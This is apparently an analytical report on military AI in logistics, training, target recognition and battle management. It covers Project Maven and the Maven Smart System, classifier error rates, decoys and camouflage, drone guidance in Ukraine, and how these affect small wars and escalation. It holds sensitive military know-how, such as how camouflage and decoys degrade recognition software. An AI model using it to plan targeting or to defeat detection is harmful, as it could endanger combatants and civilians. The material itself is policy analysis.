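# Military AI in Logistics, Training, Battle Management and Target Recognition: Effects on Small Wars and Global Stability

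## The military tasks AI is taking on, and what counts as a small war or as stability

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite image, forecasting when an engine will fail or drafting a plan of attack. *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists AI-assisted targeting among the methods now in routine use in armed conflicts. Critics fear that such software makes small wars easier to start and harder to end, and leaves nuclear-armed governments less time to think in a crisis. Supporters expect better information and fewer mistakes. Much of the disagreement depends on which task the software does.

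This report covers four military tasks that AI is taking on. Logistics means moving, supplying and monitoring people and equipment so that an operation can continue. Training means instructing and preparing military personnel. Target recognition means using software to detect and classify objects or people in sensor data as possible military targets. Battle management means tracking forces and targets, assigning weapons or units to tasks, and following the results. Target recognition and battle management together cover most of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage.

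### One patrol, from spare parts to strike assessment

An invented mission shows how the functions connect. Thirty soldiers in four vehicles have orders to inspect a valley road because someone near it has been firing mortars at their base. The work starts weeks earlier with logistics, which here covers maintenance and supply. Sensors in one vehicle's gearbox record heat and vibration, and maintenance software compares the readings with past breakdowns, the maker's specifications and the repair log. It forecasts a failure within the month, so a mechanic orders a replacement part. Other software works out which convoy should carry the part, which road to take and how much fuel the convoy needs.

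Meanwhile the platoon trains in a simulator, driving through a copy of the valley and fighting software-controlled opponents that become harder to beat as the soldiers improve. Afterwards the instructor gets an estimate of the losses the platoon would have taken.

The day before the patrol, a staff officer uses a language model to summarize three weeks of reports in one page. Planning software checks which tracks the vehicles can cross and when farm traffic is heaviest, then offers three courses of action, each a complete plan for the mission. The company commander picks one and changes the departure time.

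On the road, a small drone films the slopes ahead. A recognition program draws a box round a tube under a tree and labels it a mortar, with a confidence score of 0.71. The tube might instead be an irrigation pipe, which would make the label a false positive, a report of a target that is not there. Battle management software marks the tube on a shared map, shows which weapons are in range and estimates the damage each would do to a house sixty metres away. The commander has perhaps two minutes to decide. He looks at the video, asks the platoon leader what she can see, and orders a strike. The drone makes another pass, software compares images from before and after the strike, and an analyst has to judge whether the mortar is gone and whether anyone in the house is hurt.

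Software shaped nearly everything the commander knew in this story, even though no weapon chose its own target. UN diplomatic talks had long concentrated on the moment of attack. To widen the discussion, Grand-Clément (2023) listed 18 "upstream" tasks in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. These tasks come before the "downstream" ones of selecting and engaging (attacking) a target.

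| UNIDIR area | Upstream tasks | In the patrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command and control | 1. analyse targets; 2. choose weapons and how much of them to use; 3. assess weapon effects; 4. estimate collateral damage and ways to reduce it; 5. develop the mission plan; 6. plan for contingencies; 7. adapt manoeuvres as information arrives; 8. assess the campaign's impact | The courses of action, the list of weapons in range, the estimate for the house |
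| Information management | 9. clean, filter and fuse sensor data; 10. analyse that data; 11. analyse own, friendly and enemy capabilities; 12. analyse the environment; 13. pull out the key points; 14. pass information along the chain of command; 15. keep information and communications secure | The box round the tube, the traffic analysis, the one-page summary, the shared map |
| Logistics | 16. support the deployment; 17. assess how well people and equipment are working | The convoy, the gearbox |
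| Training | 18. train and simulate | The simulator |

Grand-Clément's headings do not match the four functions exactly. Target recognition and battle management each span two of the headings (command and control, and information management), which together contain 15 of the 18 tasks.

The line between upstream and downstream is also less clear than it looks in the table. Identifying the most relevant targets counts as upstream and selecting a target as downstream, but the commander in the valley selected from what the software had already found. Damage assessment is formally outside the study, yet experts foresaw estimates of battle damage among the future uses for task 8. Grand-Clément accepts that faster upstream analysis can speed up the decision to use force. She also suspects that governments will adopt upstream uses more readily because they are less visible and less controversial.

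The list records what experts thought was already technically feasible or would be by 2035, not what armies had bought. Grand-Clément gathered these views through interviews and a workshop in 2022 and 2023, and some are now out of date. For instance, her experts disagreed about whether automatic report writing already existed, and it clearly does now.

### Three kinds of software under one name

The program that drew a box around the tube is a classifier. Engineers train it on labelled sensor data, such as images or radar returns, until it can sort new data into categories. It gives each answer a score. It can report a target that isn't there or miss a real one, and both errors become more likely the more the scene differs from the training examples.

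Planning and forecasting software produced the gearbox forecast and the courses of action. Such software estimates future quantities or searches for the option that does best on a measure someone chose beforehand. Even with perfect data, it can go wrong if the measure is bad. For example, the route with the shortest driving time may pass every good ambush site in the valley.

A large language model, an AI system trained on text, wrote the one-page summary. Such models can also answer questions, plan and use software. Their typical fault is hallucination, which means making a fluent statement that has no basis in the reports.

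An essay from the Hoover Institution divides the field differently. It groups language models with other tools that find patterns in large data sets, and adds learned behaviour, such as a drone's ability to steer round trees. It also warns that all current AI is probabilistic, whereas traditional software always gives the same output for the same input. This is only partly right. A language model, as people usually run it, may give different answers to the same question, but a trained classifier will normally give the same picture the same score every time, and the uncertainty is whether that score is correct.

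The kind of software does not determine who makes the decision. A decision-support system sorts information or proposes actions for a person who decides, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same classifier can be used in either. Autonomy does not require AI. The Hoover essay points out that the Patriot air-defence system and the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System can engage targets on their own once their crews allow it, and neither contains AI in the modern sense. Some drones fall between the two categories. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" guidance to counter jamming, which cuts the link between pilot and drone. If the pilot picked the target before the link failed and the drone just keeps flying at it, a human made the selection, but a drone that goes looking for another target has become an autonomous weapon.

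*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers and officials should, as far as possible, drop the word "AI" from these debates and name the system they mean, because a criticism of one system may not hold for another. Its clearest example compares two intelligence tools. Clearview AI sells face recognition, to which the familiar worries about bias and false positives fully apply. Primer sells software that filters, translates and summarises intercepted speech. A speaker's looks are irrelevant to it, and the danger is that it will flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

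The argument also applies to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Automation bias is a serious objection to software that recommends targets to an officer. It is a much weaker objection to an autonomous weapon, which gives no one a recommendation to accept. The concern there is whether the weapon is reliable and predictable.

Grand-Clément's experts, by contrast, described effects that differed little, if at all, from one functional area to the next: poor data, reasoning that nobody can inspect, overreliance and a faster tempo of operations. The two findings are partly compatible, because "poor data" covers different problems. A face database that lacks certain kinds of face needs a different repair from a speech model that was not trained on a regional accent.

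But dropping the word altogether would go too far. Tempo increases when maintenance, recognition and planning all speed up together, and a review of one system at a time would miss this. Some products also include several kinds of software. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines image recognition, text analysis and a plain-language query tool, and is open to the faults of each. They also concede that an intelligence tool and a target-recommending tool can make the same mistake, with only the consequences differing. The narrower version of their claim still holds. Anyone who argues that AI makes war more likely or deadlier has to specify which software is doing which task, and for whom.

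### What counts as a small war

The most widely used measure of armed conflict is based on deaths. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), in Sweden, records a state-based armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, fight over government or territory and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) classifies a conflict with 25 to 999 such deaths in a year as "minor" and one with 1,000 or more as a "war". According to UCDP's guide to battle-related deaths, the count includes civilians killed in the fighting but excludes people who die of hunger or disease and victims of attacks aimed only at civilians. For 2025, Uppsala University (2026), in *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states*, reported 65 state-based conflicts, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen were wars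 and the other 52, or four in five, were minor.

UCDP requires at least 25 deaths in a calendar year, so 30 deaths between June and September count as a conflict, but 30 spread from November to February may not. SIPRI calls a conflict "high-intensity" from 1,000 deaths and "major" above 10,000. It counted six conflicts between states in 2025, while UCDP counted eight. Our World in Data, a research site, notes that some sources set the minimum at 500 or 1,000 deaths and that others include disputes in which nobody died.

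Under a rival definition, a small-scale conflict is one limited in forces, area or aims. This includes counter-insurgency, proxy war, border clashes and short strike campaigns. The definition suits questions about AI better because a government deciding whether to fight weighs its own stake and cannot know the final toll. But it is easier to abuse, because leaders announce modest aims and then enlarge them. A war that is limited for one side may also be a fight for survival for the other.

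The two definitions give different results in Somalia. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counted at least 207 American strikes in President Trump's second term by July 2026, compared with 48 in the whole of President Biden's term. The campaign is limited for Washington, but for Somalis it is part of a war. UCDP puts deaths in the country's state-based fighting at a little over 3,000 in 2025, and its page *Government of Somalia* attributes over 2,900 to the conflict between the government and al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's East African branch. The codebook treats a state that sends troops to help one side as a "secondary party", which forms no new pair of opponents and needs no death toll of its own, so an intervening power's small war can be recorded only as part of a larger one.

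The clash between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is small on either definition. The two countries exchanged strikes for four days and agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. UCDP's *India – Pakistan* page lists the conflict as active again, which requires at least 25 deaths. India's fight with Maoist rebels killed more people that year and, according to UCDP, accounted for more than half of all deaths from organised violence in the country. But the Maoist conflict carried no comparable risk of nuclear war, so a death count is a poor guide to how dangerous a conflict is.

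The American campaign against Iran is the hardest to classify. It began on 28 February 2026 with air and missile strikes, alongside Israel. The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and killing him is hard to describe as a limited aim. By June, *The costs of the Iran war* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times, put reported Iranian deaths above 3,000, including at least 175 at a school, by Iranian officials' count.

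The campaign also went on for months. Washington declared Operation Epic Fury over on 7 July, but Turse (2026), in *U.S. Has Suffered More Casualties In Iran …*, reported in late September that 444 of the 880 American casualties, counting dead and wounded, came after the announcement. In early December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, a naval blockade and continuing strikes at lower intensity. The strike campaign had become a large war, judged by its deaths and its aims.

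The war in Ukraine has always clearly been a large war, fought over a state's territory and independence. Uppsala University recorded at least 94,700 battle-related deaths there in 2025, about 62 per cent of the world total.

Ukraine is therefore evidence only about the technology, such as how well recognition software works under jamming or what crews do when it fails. The same is true of Gaza, also among the deadliest wars of 2025. Iran provides mostly the same kind of evidence, though it also shows that a campaign of strikes can continue after its declared end. None of these wars can show that AI makes small conflicts more frequent. Evidence for that has to come from conflicts more like Somalia or the India–Pakistan clash.

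### Escalation and stability

A small war becomes a problem for global stability when it escalates, meaning that its intensity or scope increases. In a 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear risk, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer distinguish three kinds of escalation.

Escalation is deliberate when a state means to intensify the conflict, as when a government that is losing a border fight bombs the enemy's air bases to force a ceasefire. It is inadvertent when the state acts on purpose but does not foresee the result, probably because it has crossed a line that mattered to its rival. For example, the bombs might hit a radar that the attacker thought was only for air defence, but that the defender also needs to warn of a nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, as when a crew fires across the border because its screen shows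 a truck as a missile launcher.

Decision-support software makes these distinctions harder to draw. A leader who orders a strike because a system has wrongly reported an incoming attack intends to escalate but is mistaken. Chernavskikh and Palayer treat judgements based on faulty information as a form of misperception or miscalculation, separate from a calculated choice to escalate. This classification is more useful because the remedy is to improve the warning system and allow more time to check it, and deterring the leader would not help.

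The same paper defines strategic stability as nuclear-armed states having no incentive to launch a first nuclear strike. A broader usage also requires that they have no incentive to race for new arms. Crisis stability means that neither side expects to gain by striking first in a confrontation. For example, a government that trusts its missile submarines to survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is false. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressure to build new weapons for fear of falling behind, as when two rivals leave their arsenals alone because neither is developing anything that would cancel out the other's.

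A single step can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken another. If a state puts more of its missiles on submarines, it can retaliate more reliably, which lowers the pressure to fire early in a crisis. But its rival may respond by building more missiles.

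## Recognising targets from images and signals

Target recognition comes early in the kill chain, so its mistakes affect every later step. Battle management software can only assign a weapon to something that a person or a program has already found. Armed forces have tried to automate this work for decades. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) describes the programs of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle, because changes in weather, lighting or terrain disrupted them. Those programs looked for features that engineers had specified by hand. Current programs learn the features from examples and are much more capable, but they are still brittle.

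### From labelled images to a score

To build software that finds missile launchers in satellite images, for example, people first draw a labelled box round every launcher in a large collection of images. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book about Project Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known recognition programme, began in 2017 by looking for objects in drone video.

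The collection also has to include negative examples, such as fuel tankers, cranes and timber lorries. Without them, the software may classify any long vehicle as a launcher. Pierson writes that in intelligence work negative examples often matter as much as positive ones.

The software is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers that turns the brightness values in an image into a score between 0 and 1. The numbers start out random, so the first scores are worthless. A training program compares each score with the human label and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the images, launchers get high scores and tankers get low ones. Engineers then test the network on labelled images they held back from training. If those images show the same desert as the training images, a good result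 is only weak evidence of how well the network will perform in a forest.

The method also works on other signals. Radar satellites record the echoes of their own pulses, so they work at night and through cloud. Infrared cameras record heat, and radio receivers pick up transmissions. The method needs separate labelled examples for each kind of data.

Labelling images is tedious, and labelling errors carry over into the model. Manson told The Wire China that Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images when fed up. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

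The system alerts the commander only when an object's score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. The tube under the tree in the valley scored 0.71, so he would get an alert with a threshold of 0.6 but not with one of 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers that are half hidden or badly lit, but also flags more tankers that resemble launchers. Better training can reduce both errors, but for a given model and set of images, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

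### Why most alarms can be false

In a hypothetical region, 200 of 100,000 vehicles are launchers. At a medium threshold, the model detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,800 vehicles. It therefore finds 180 launchers, misses 20 and raises 998 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. The other rows in the table below show what might happen if the operators moved the threshold.

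| Threshold | Launchers found | Other vehicles flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 194 | 4,990 | 4% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 140 | 100 | 58% |

An analyst who only wants to know where to look next might accept the low threshold, but an officer preparing a strike should want the high threshold or a stricter one, even though either would miss at least 60 launchers.

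The result at the middle setting is poor because launchers are rare. Before an alarm, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 499. The model flags 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other vehicles, so an alarm multiplies those odds by 90. They become 90 to 499, a probability of 15 per cent. If the same model examined a military column in which half the vehicles were launchers, 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

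False alarms are a particular problem in small wars. In a counter-insurgency, a few fighters move among a large civilian population, so software that did well against an armoured column will produce a much higher proportion of false alarms. Its confidence scores can mislead for the same reason. If half the vehicles in the training images were launchers, alarms scored 0.99 may be correct 99% of the time in testing but only about 15% of the time where launchers are much rarer.

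A second check removes most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose another system with the same error rates examines the 1,178 flagged vehicles. It confirms 162 of the 180 launchers and about 10 of the 998 other vehicles, so 94 per cent of the confirmed alarms are right. It also misses another 18 launchers, which brings the total missed to 38.

But it is hard to make the second system's errors independent of the first's. Suppose most of the false alarms are timber lorries whose load looks like a missile tube from above, and both systems learned from the same images. If the second system makes the same decisions as the first throughout, it confirms all 998 false alarms and the share of correct alarms stays at 15 per cent. Even if it repeats only a tenth of the first one's false alarms, it confirms roughly 100 for that reason and another 9 by chance, and only 60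 per cent of the confirmed alarms are right.

Armies usually rely on a human as the second check, but a reviewer who looks at the same picture with a box already drawn on it is not fully independent. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, quotes an officer from Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Pierson wants targeting outputs validated across sensors, conditions and time, which is closer to an independent check. A radar is unlikely to repeat a camera's mistake about a shadow, although a metal dummy of the right shape might fool both.

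### Project Maven's record

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in December 2017, a week into Maven's first combat trials, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus, however, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them. The 80 per cent figure may have been optimistic, or both figures could be true, since a model can recognise 80 per cent of the vehicles in a scene and still raise mostly false alarms.

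Users also complained that the boxes flickered on and off. Manson explained in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this happened because the software scored each video frame separately.

The most quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited these figures again during the war with Iran, but they describe the software of 2024 or earlier. They also omit the rate of false alarms, so readers can't calculate what share of Maven's alerts was right. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that the human figure comes from analysts working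 with a single Army formation, the 18th Airborne Corps. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline, so 84 per cent is an unreliable estimate of how well people perform in general.

Newer evidence is patchy. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was making ten false detections per square kilometre well after it arrived in Ukraine. From 2023 the Maven team collected a huge number of images of Chinese ships, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Even so, Manson said in 2026 that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". The NGA has set formal criteria for judging such models. MeriTalk reported that the agency had accredited two, one of them from its own part of Maven, but accreditation does not show a model's error rates.

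Pierson nevertheless calls the technology mature and blames institutions for adopting it slowly. Her case is strongest for change detection, in which software compares a new image with an older one and marks what has moved. A rough result is enough there because an analyst reviews it next. She acknowledges that targeting is harder. It may require telling a T-72 tank from the newer T-90, a distinction with legal and escalation consequences, and the labels go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment. Modern War Institute (2026) similarly argues that algorithms can search more data than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

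Speed is useful and sometimes protects people. *Point, click, destroy* describes a planned American drone strike in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice that a shepherd had entered the frame. When the Maven team ran the same video through its software, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second.

### Changed terrain, camouflage and decoys

Maven's models lost much of their accuracy when they were used in new places. Their success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models could not pick out objects in snow, and they were useless for assessing damage because they could not distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. Contractors retrained them on satellite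 images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the scores began to recover. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

The damage can be repaired, given fresh images and time. A long counter-insurgency offers both, at least in principle, but a short clash may not. The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan would have left very little time to collect images, label them and retrain a model. Secrecy rules can slow the work further because they often keep developers from the images they need. Pierson adds that approval procedures tend to prevent changes to a model once it has passed the test.

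Changing the sensor can harm target recognition as much as changing the country. In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental targeting program that did well in perfect conditions. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that performance collapsed after a small change in the angle from which the sensor viewed the missiles. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, with a reported confidence of 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. Raising the confidence threshold would not have solved this, because many of the wrong answers presumably had high scores. At sea, spray on the lens can cause trouble for a boat with only one camera.

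An enemy will also try to cause these failures deliberately. Camouflage mainly causes missed targets. If it halved the detection rate in the launcher example to 45 per cent, the model would find only 90 launchers but still raise 998 false alarms, and the share of correct alarms would fall to 8 per cent. Decoys mainly cause false alarms, and they can also draw expensive weapons away from real targets. A cheap dummy may look real to a camera but too cold to an infrared sensor, though a better one may include a heat source.

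Low-tech concealment has worked against advanced forces before. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?* (Kirichenko, 2025) cites Hezbollah's use of fire-suppression blankets to hide missile launch sites from Israel in 2006. Ukrainian experience doesn't yet support a Russian military blogger's prediction, quoted in the same article, that AI will make camouflage impossible because software can continually review all reconnaissance data and notice the slightest change. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone firm Aero Center, told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open.

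### Guiding a drone and choosing its target

Matviyuk's figure is much lower than the success rates often reported for Ukrainian drones, but most of those rates measure a different task, last-stretch guidance. In this task, a pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then follows that patch of the image from one frame to the next and steers to keep it in the centre. Litnarovych (2026) puts this phase at the last several hundred metres before impact. The software does not need to identify the object or pick one launcher out of 500 vehicles, though it may lose the vehicle behind a tree or drift onto another vehicle.

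Software that chooses what to attack must search the whole scene, classify what it finds and select a target, so it faces the full problem of rare targets and false alarms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that drones that find and attack a target on their own are a much harder technology than most drones flown in Ukraine. She adds that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the American drones she investigated.

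*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the source of the best-known hit rates for guidance. It found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, a gain Breaking Defense (2025) summed up as "three- or four-fold". The Decoder notes that the report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and defence manufacturers. These people know the subject, but some of them sell the product, and interviews are not a controlled trial. Kirichenko (2025), writing in October, gave a similar final rate of around 80 per cent but a starting rate of 30 to 50 per cent, without naming who had measured either. On those numbers the improvement is roughly twofold.

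Results from individual units show how far trials and combat can differ. RBC-Ukraine reported that one frontline unit tested a guidance module and hit its target with all of the first ten launches. A pilot in another unit, the Nemesis brigade, said that roughly half of its first 20 combat strikes had succeeded. The sample is small, so if exactly ten succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The count is still more informative than a demonstration because it comes from the people who flew the drones in combat.

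The firmest figures for 2026 show how much AI guidance is used. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet drones, which can fly more than 200 kilometres, at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The source gave no hit rate. Trench Art dates the large-scale spread of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for medium-range drones like the Hornet.

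The Hornet also blurs the line between guiding a weapon to a target and choosing the target. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own, and the Hoover Institution essay gives their unreliability outside the training data as the reason people still piloted them. Janes describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, but that capability does not show how often an operator picked the target first. The Ukrainian report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (УНН, September 2026) still concluded that the technology could not fully replace the operator.

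Recognising targets with AI does not require a large computer. Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine runs models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest chips. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Kirichenko reports that adding AI-based targeting to a drone can cost as little as $25. Poorly trained kits reached the Ukrainian front in large numbers in 2024 and quickly failed, but a poor state or an armed group could afford to try the technology.

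### From a recognised object to a lawful target

A drone's hit rate measures how often it reached the object it was tracking. Deciding whether that object should have been attacked is both a legal and a technical question. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but applies a similar definition. A camera can help establish an object's nature and location, but establishing its purpose and current use usually requires other evidence.

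A correct label can still lead to an unlawful strike. A system may correctly label a surrendering man as a soldier, but attacking him is a crime. Appearance can also mislead, since Russian forces have driven civilian cars into battle and some Russian soldiers have put on Ukrainian uniforms. A building can look the same after its use changes. The Iranian school that an American missile hit in February 2026 had once been part of the adjacent military base, as Defense One (2026) reported. Software that scores people as suspected fighters, such as Israel's Lavender, has no distinctive vehicle or weapon to recognise, so it has to infer their status from indirect signs.

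Frank Whitworth, who then led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants takes "layers" of data. These might include a week of observation, intercepted messages or a report from someone nearby. Like the second check in the launcher example, they help only if they are independent. If three databases contain the same outdated entry copied from one source, their agreement is not extra evidence that the entry is correct.

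Attacking even a confirmed military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander in the valley therefore has to consider the house sixty metres from the mortar. A recognition model that can find a person in the yard still cannot count the people indoors. The Maven Smart System, the command software that grew out of the project, outlines schools and hospitals in blue on its map, but these outlines are only as reliable as the records used to draw them.

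The presence of civilians should also affect where operators set the threshold. Manson told Hendrix that American officials see a miss at sea, which hits water, very differently from a miss in a city, and that the armed forces would probably accept more risk in wartime. A threshold suited to ocean that merchant ships have left would be reckless over a town. Yet Pierson finds little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores, so the choice may fall to whoever configured the software or is at the screen.

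## Battle management software and the speed of decisions

Once software has found a possible target, someone has to decide whether to attack it, with which weapon and when. Battle management software organises those decisions. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It takes some of its data from Project Maven's recognition models.

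### From detection to damage report

Maven first combines many feeds on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to consult several unconnected systems and printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. This is his recollection of the problem that his own project set out to solve.

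When a recognition model labels something in a video feed, a yellow box appears around it. A user who thinks the object is worth attacking nominates it, which moves it into a queue for further work. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, saying "left click, right click, left click" as he did this in a demonstration. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that users can also ask for lists by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. The ranking depends on how someone has defined "importance", since an air commander might want the radars first and a naval commander the anti-ship missiles.

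The next step is weapon matching, in which an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software then drafts a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, users watch the results on surveillance feeds. According to Klare, the system can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A model that misidentifies wrecked tanks as intact, as Maven's once did in Ukraine, would put them back on the list.

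Maven speeds up only parts of the military's targeting process, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) divides into six steps. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches munitions to targets, a lawyer explains the consequences of different strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Software can shorten the search for a suitable aircraft far more than it can shorten a lawyer's thinking about a disputed building.

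### What the language model added

In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to classified networks. Maven users could then ask questions in ordinary language and search documents they had uploaded. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

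The parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and separate vision models, not Claude, find the objects in images. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets and mainly helps the other modules work together. Klare, however, writes that the combined system generates and ranks target lists. Both accounts may be true, but then Defense One's distinction offers little reassurance, because if an officer asks for the ten most important radar sites, the answer determines which sites he looks at first, whichever module ranked them.

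An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting would be fifty times faster, but neither figure comes with a baseline or a definition of targeting speed. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses and was recruiting other suppliers.

Maven's use has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir claims that the user base doubled every six months for more than two years. The public figures fit that claim up to January 2026 but imply a doubling time of about eight months between January and September. In October the Marine Corps opened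 the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). But Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so the user count is a poor measure of how many people work on targeting.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole process from finding targets to firing on them, and some exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. The study reports the best-known staffing comparison, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

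Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise. The study deliberately leaves out operational details, so readers can't see how anyone measured "performance". Practice targets do not hide among civilians or shoot back. Satellites, networks and computers also improved greatly in the twenty years between the two cells, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference. Some of the labour moved elsewhere, since at least 21 software and AI companies helped to develop the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the study for a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but Probasco compared numbers of staff.

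A large saving is still plausible because, without Maven, soldiers collected the data, sought permission and matched munitions by hand. Army leaders now want the system to support 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the 20 people in the cell shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force came closer to a controlled comparison in 2025, with three experiments called DASH. In each, companies built planning tools and the Air Force compared the results with the work of human staff. It said the tools in the first round made planning seven times faster without adding errors.

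The second round tested matching weapons to targets. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software produced about 400 times as many plans per minute and delivered its first set about 120 times sooner. Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. An official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, rated the software about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true if the people also made many bad plans.

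Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to review 6,000 of them. In practice, software would have to discard most of them first, so officers would need to check why it discarded those as well as review the few plans that reached them.

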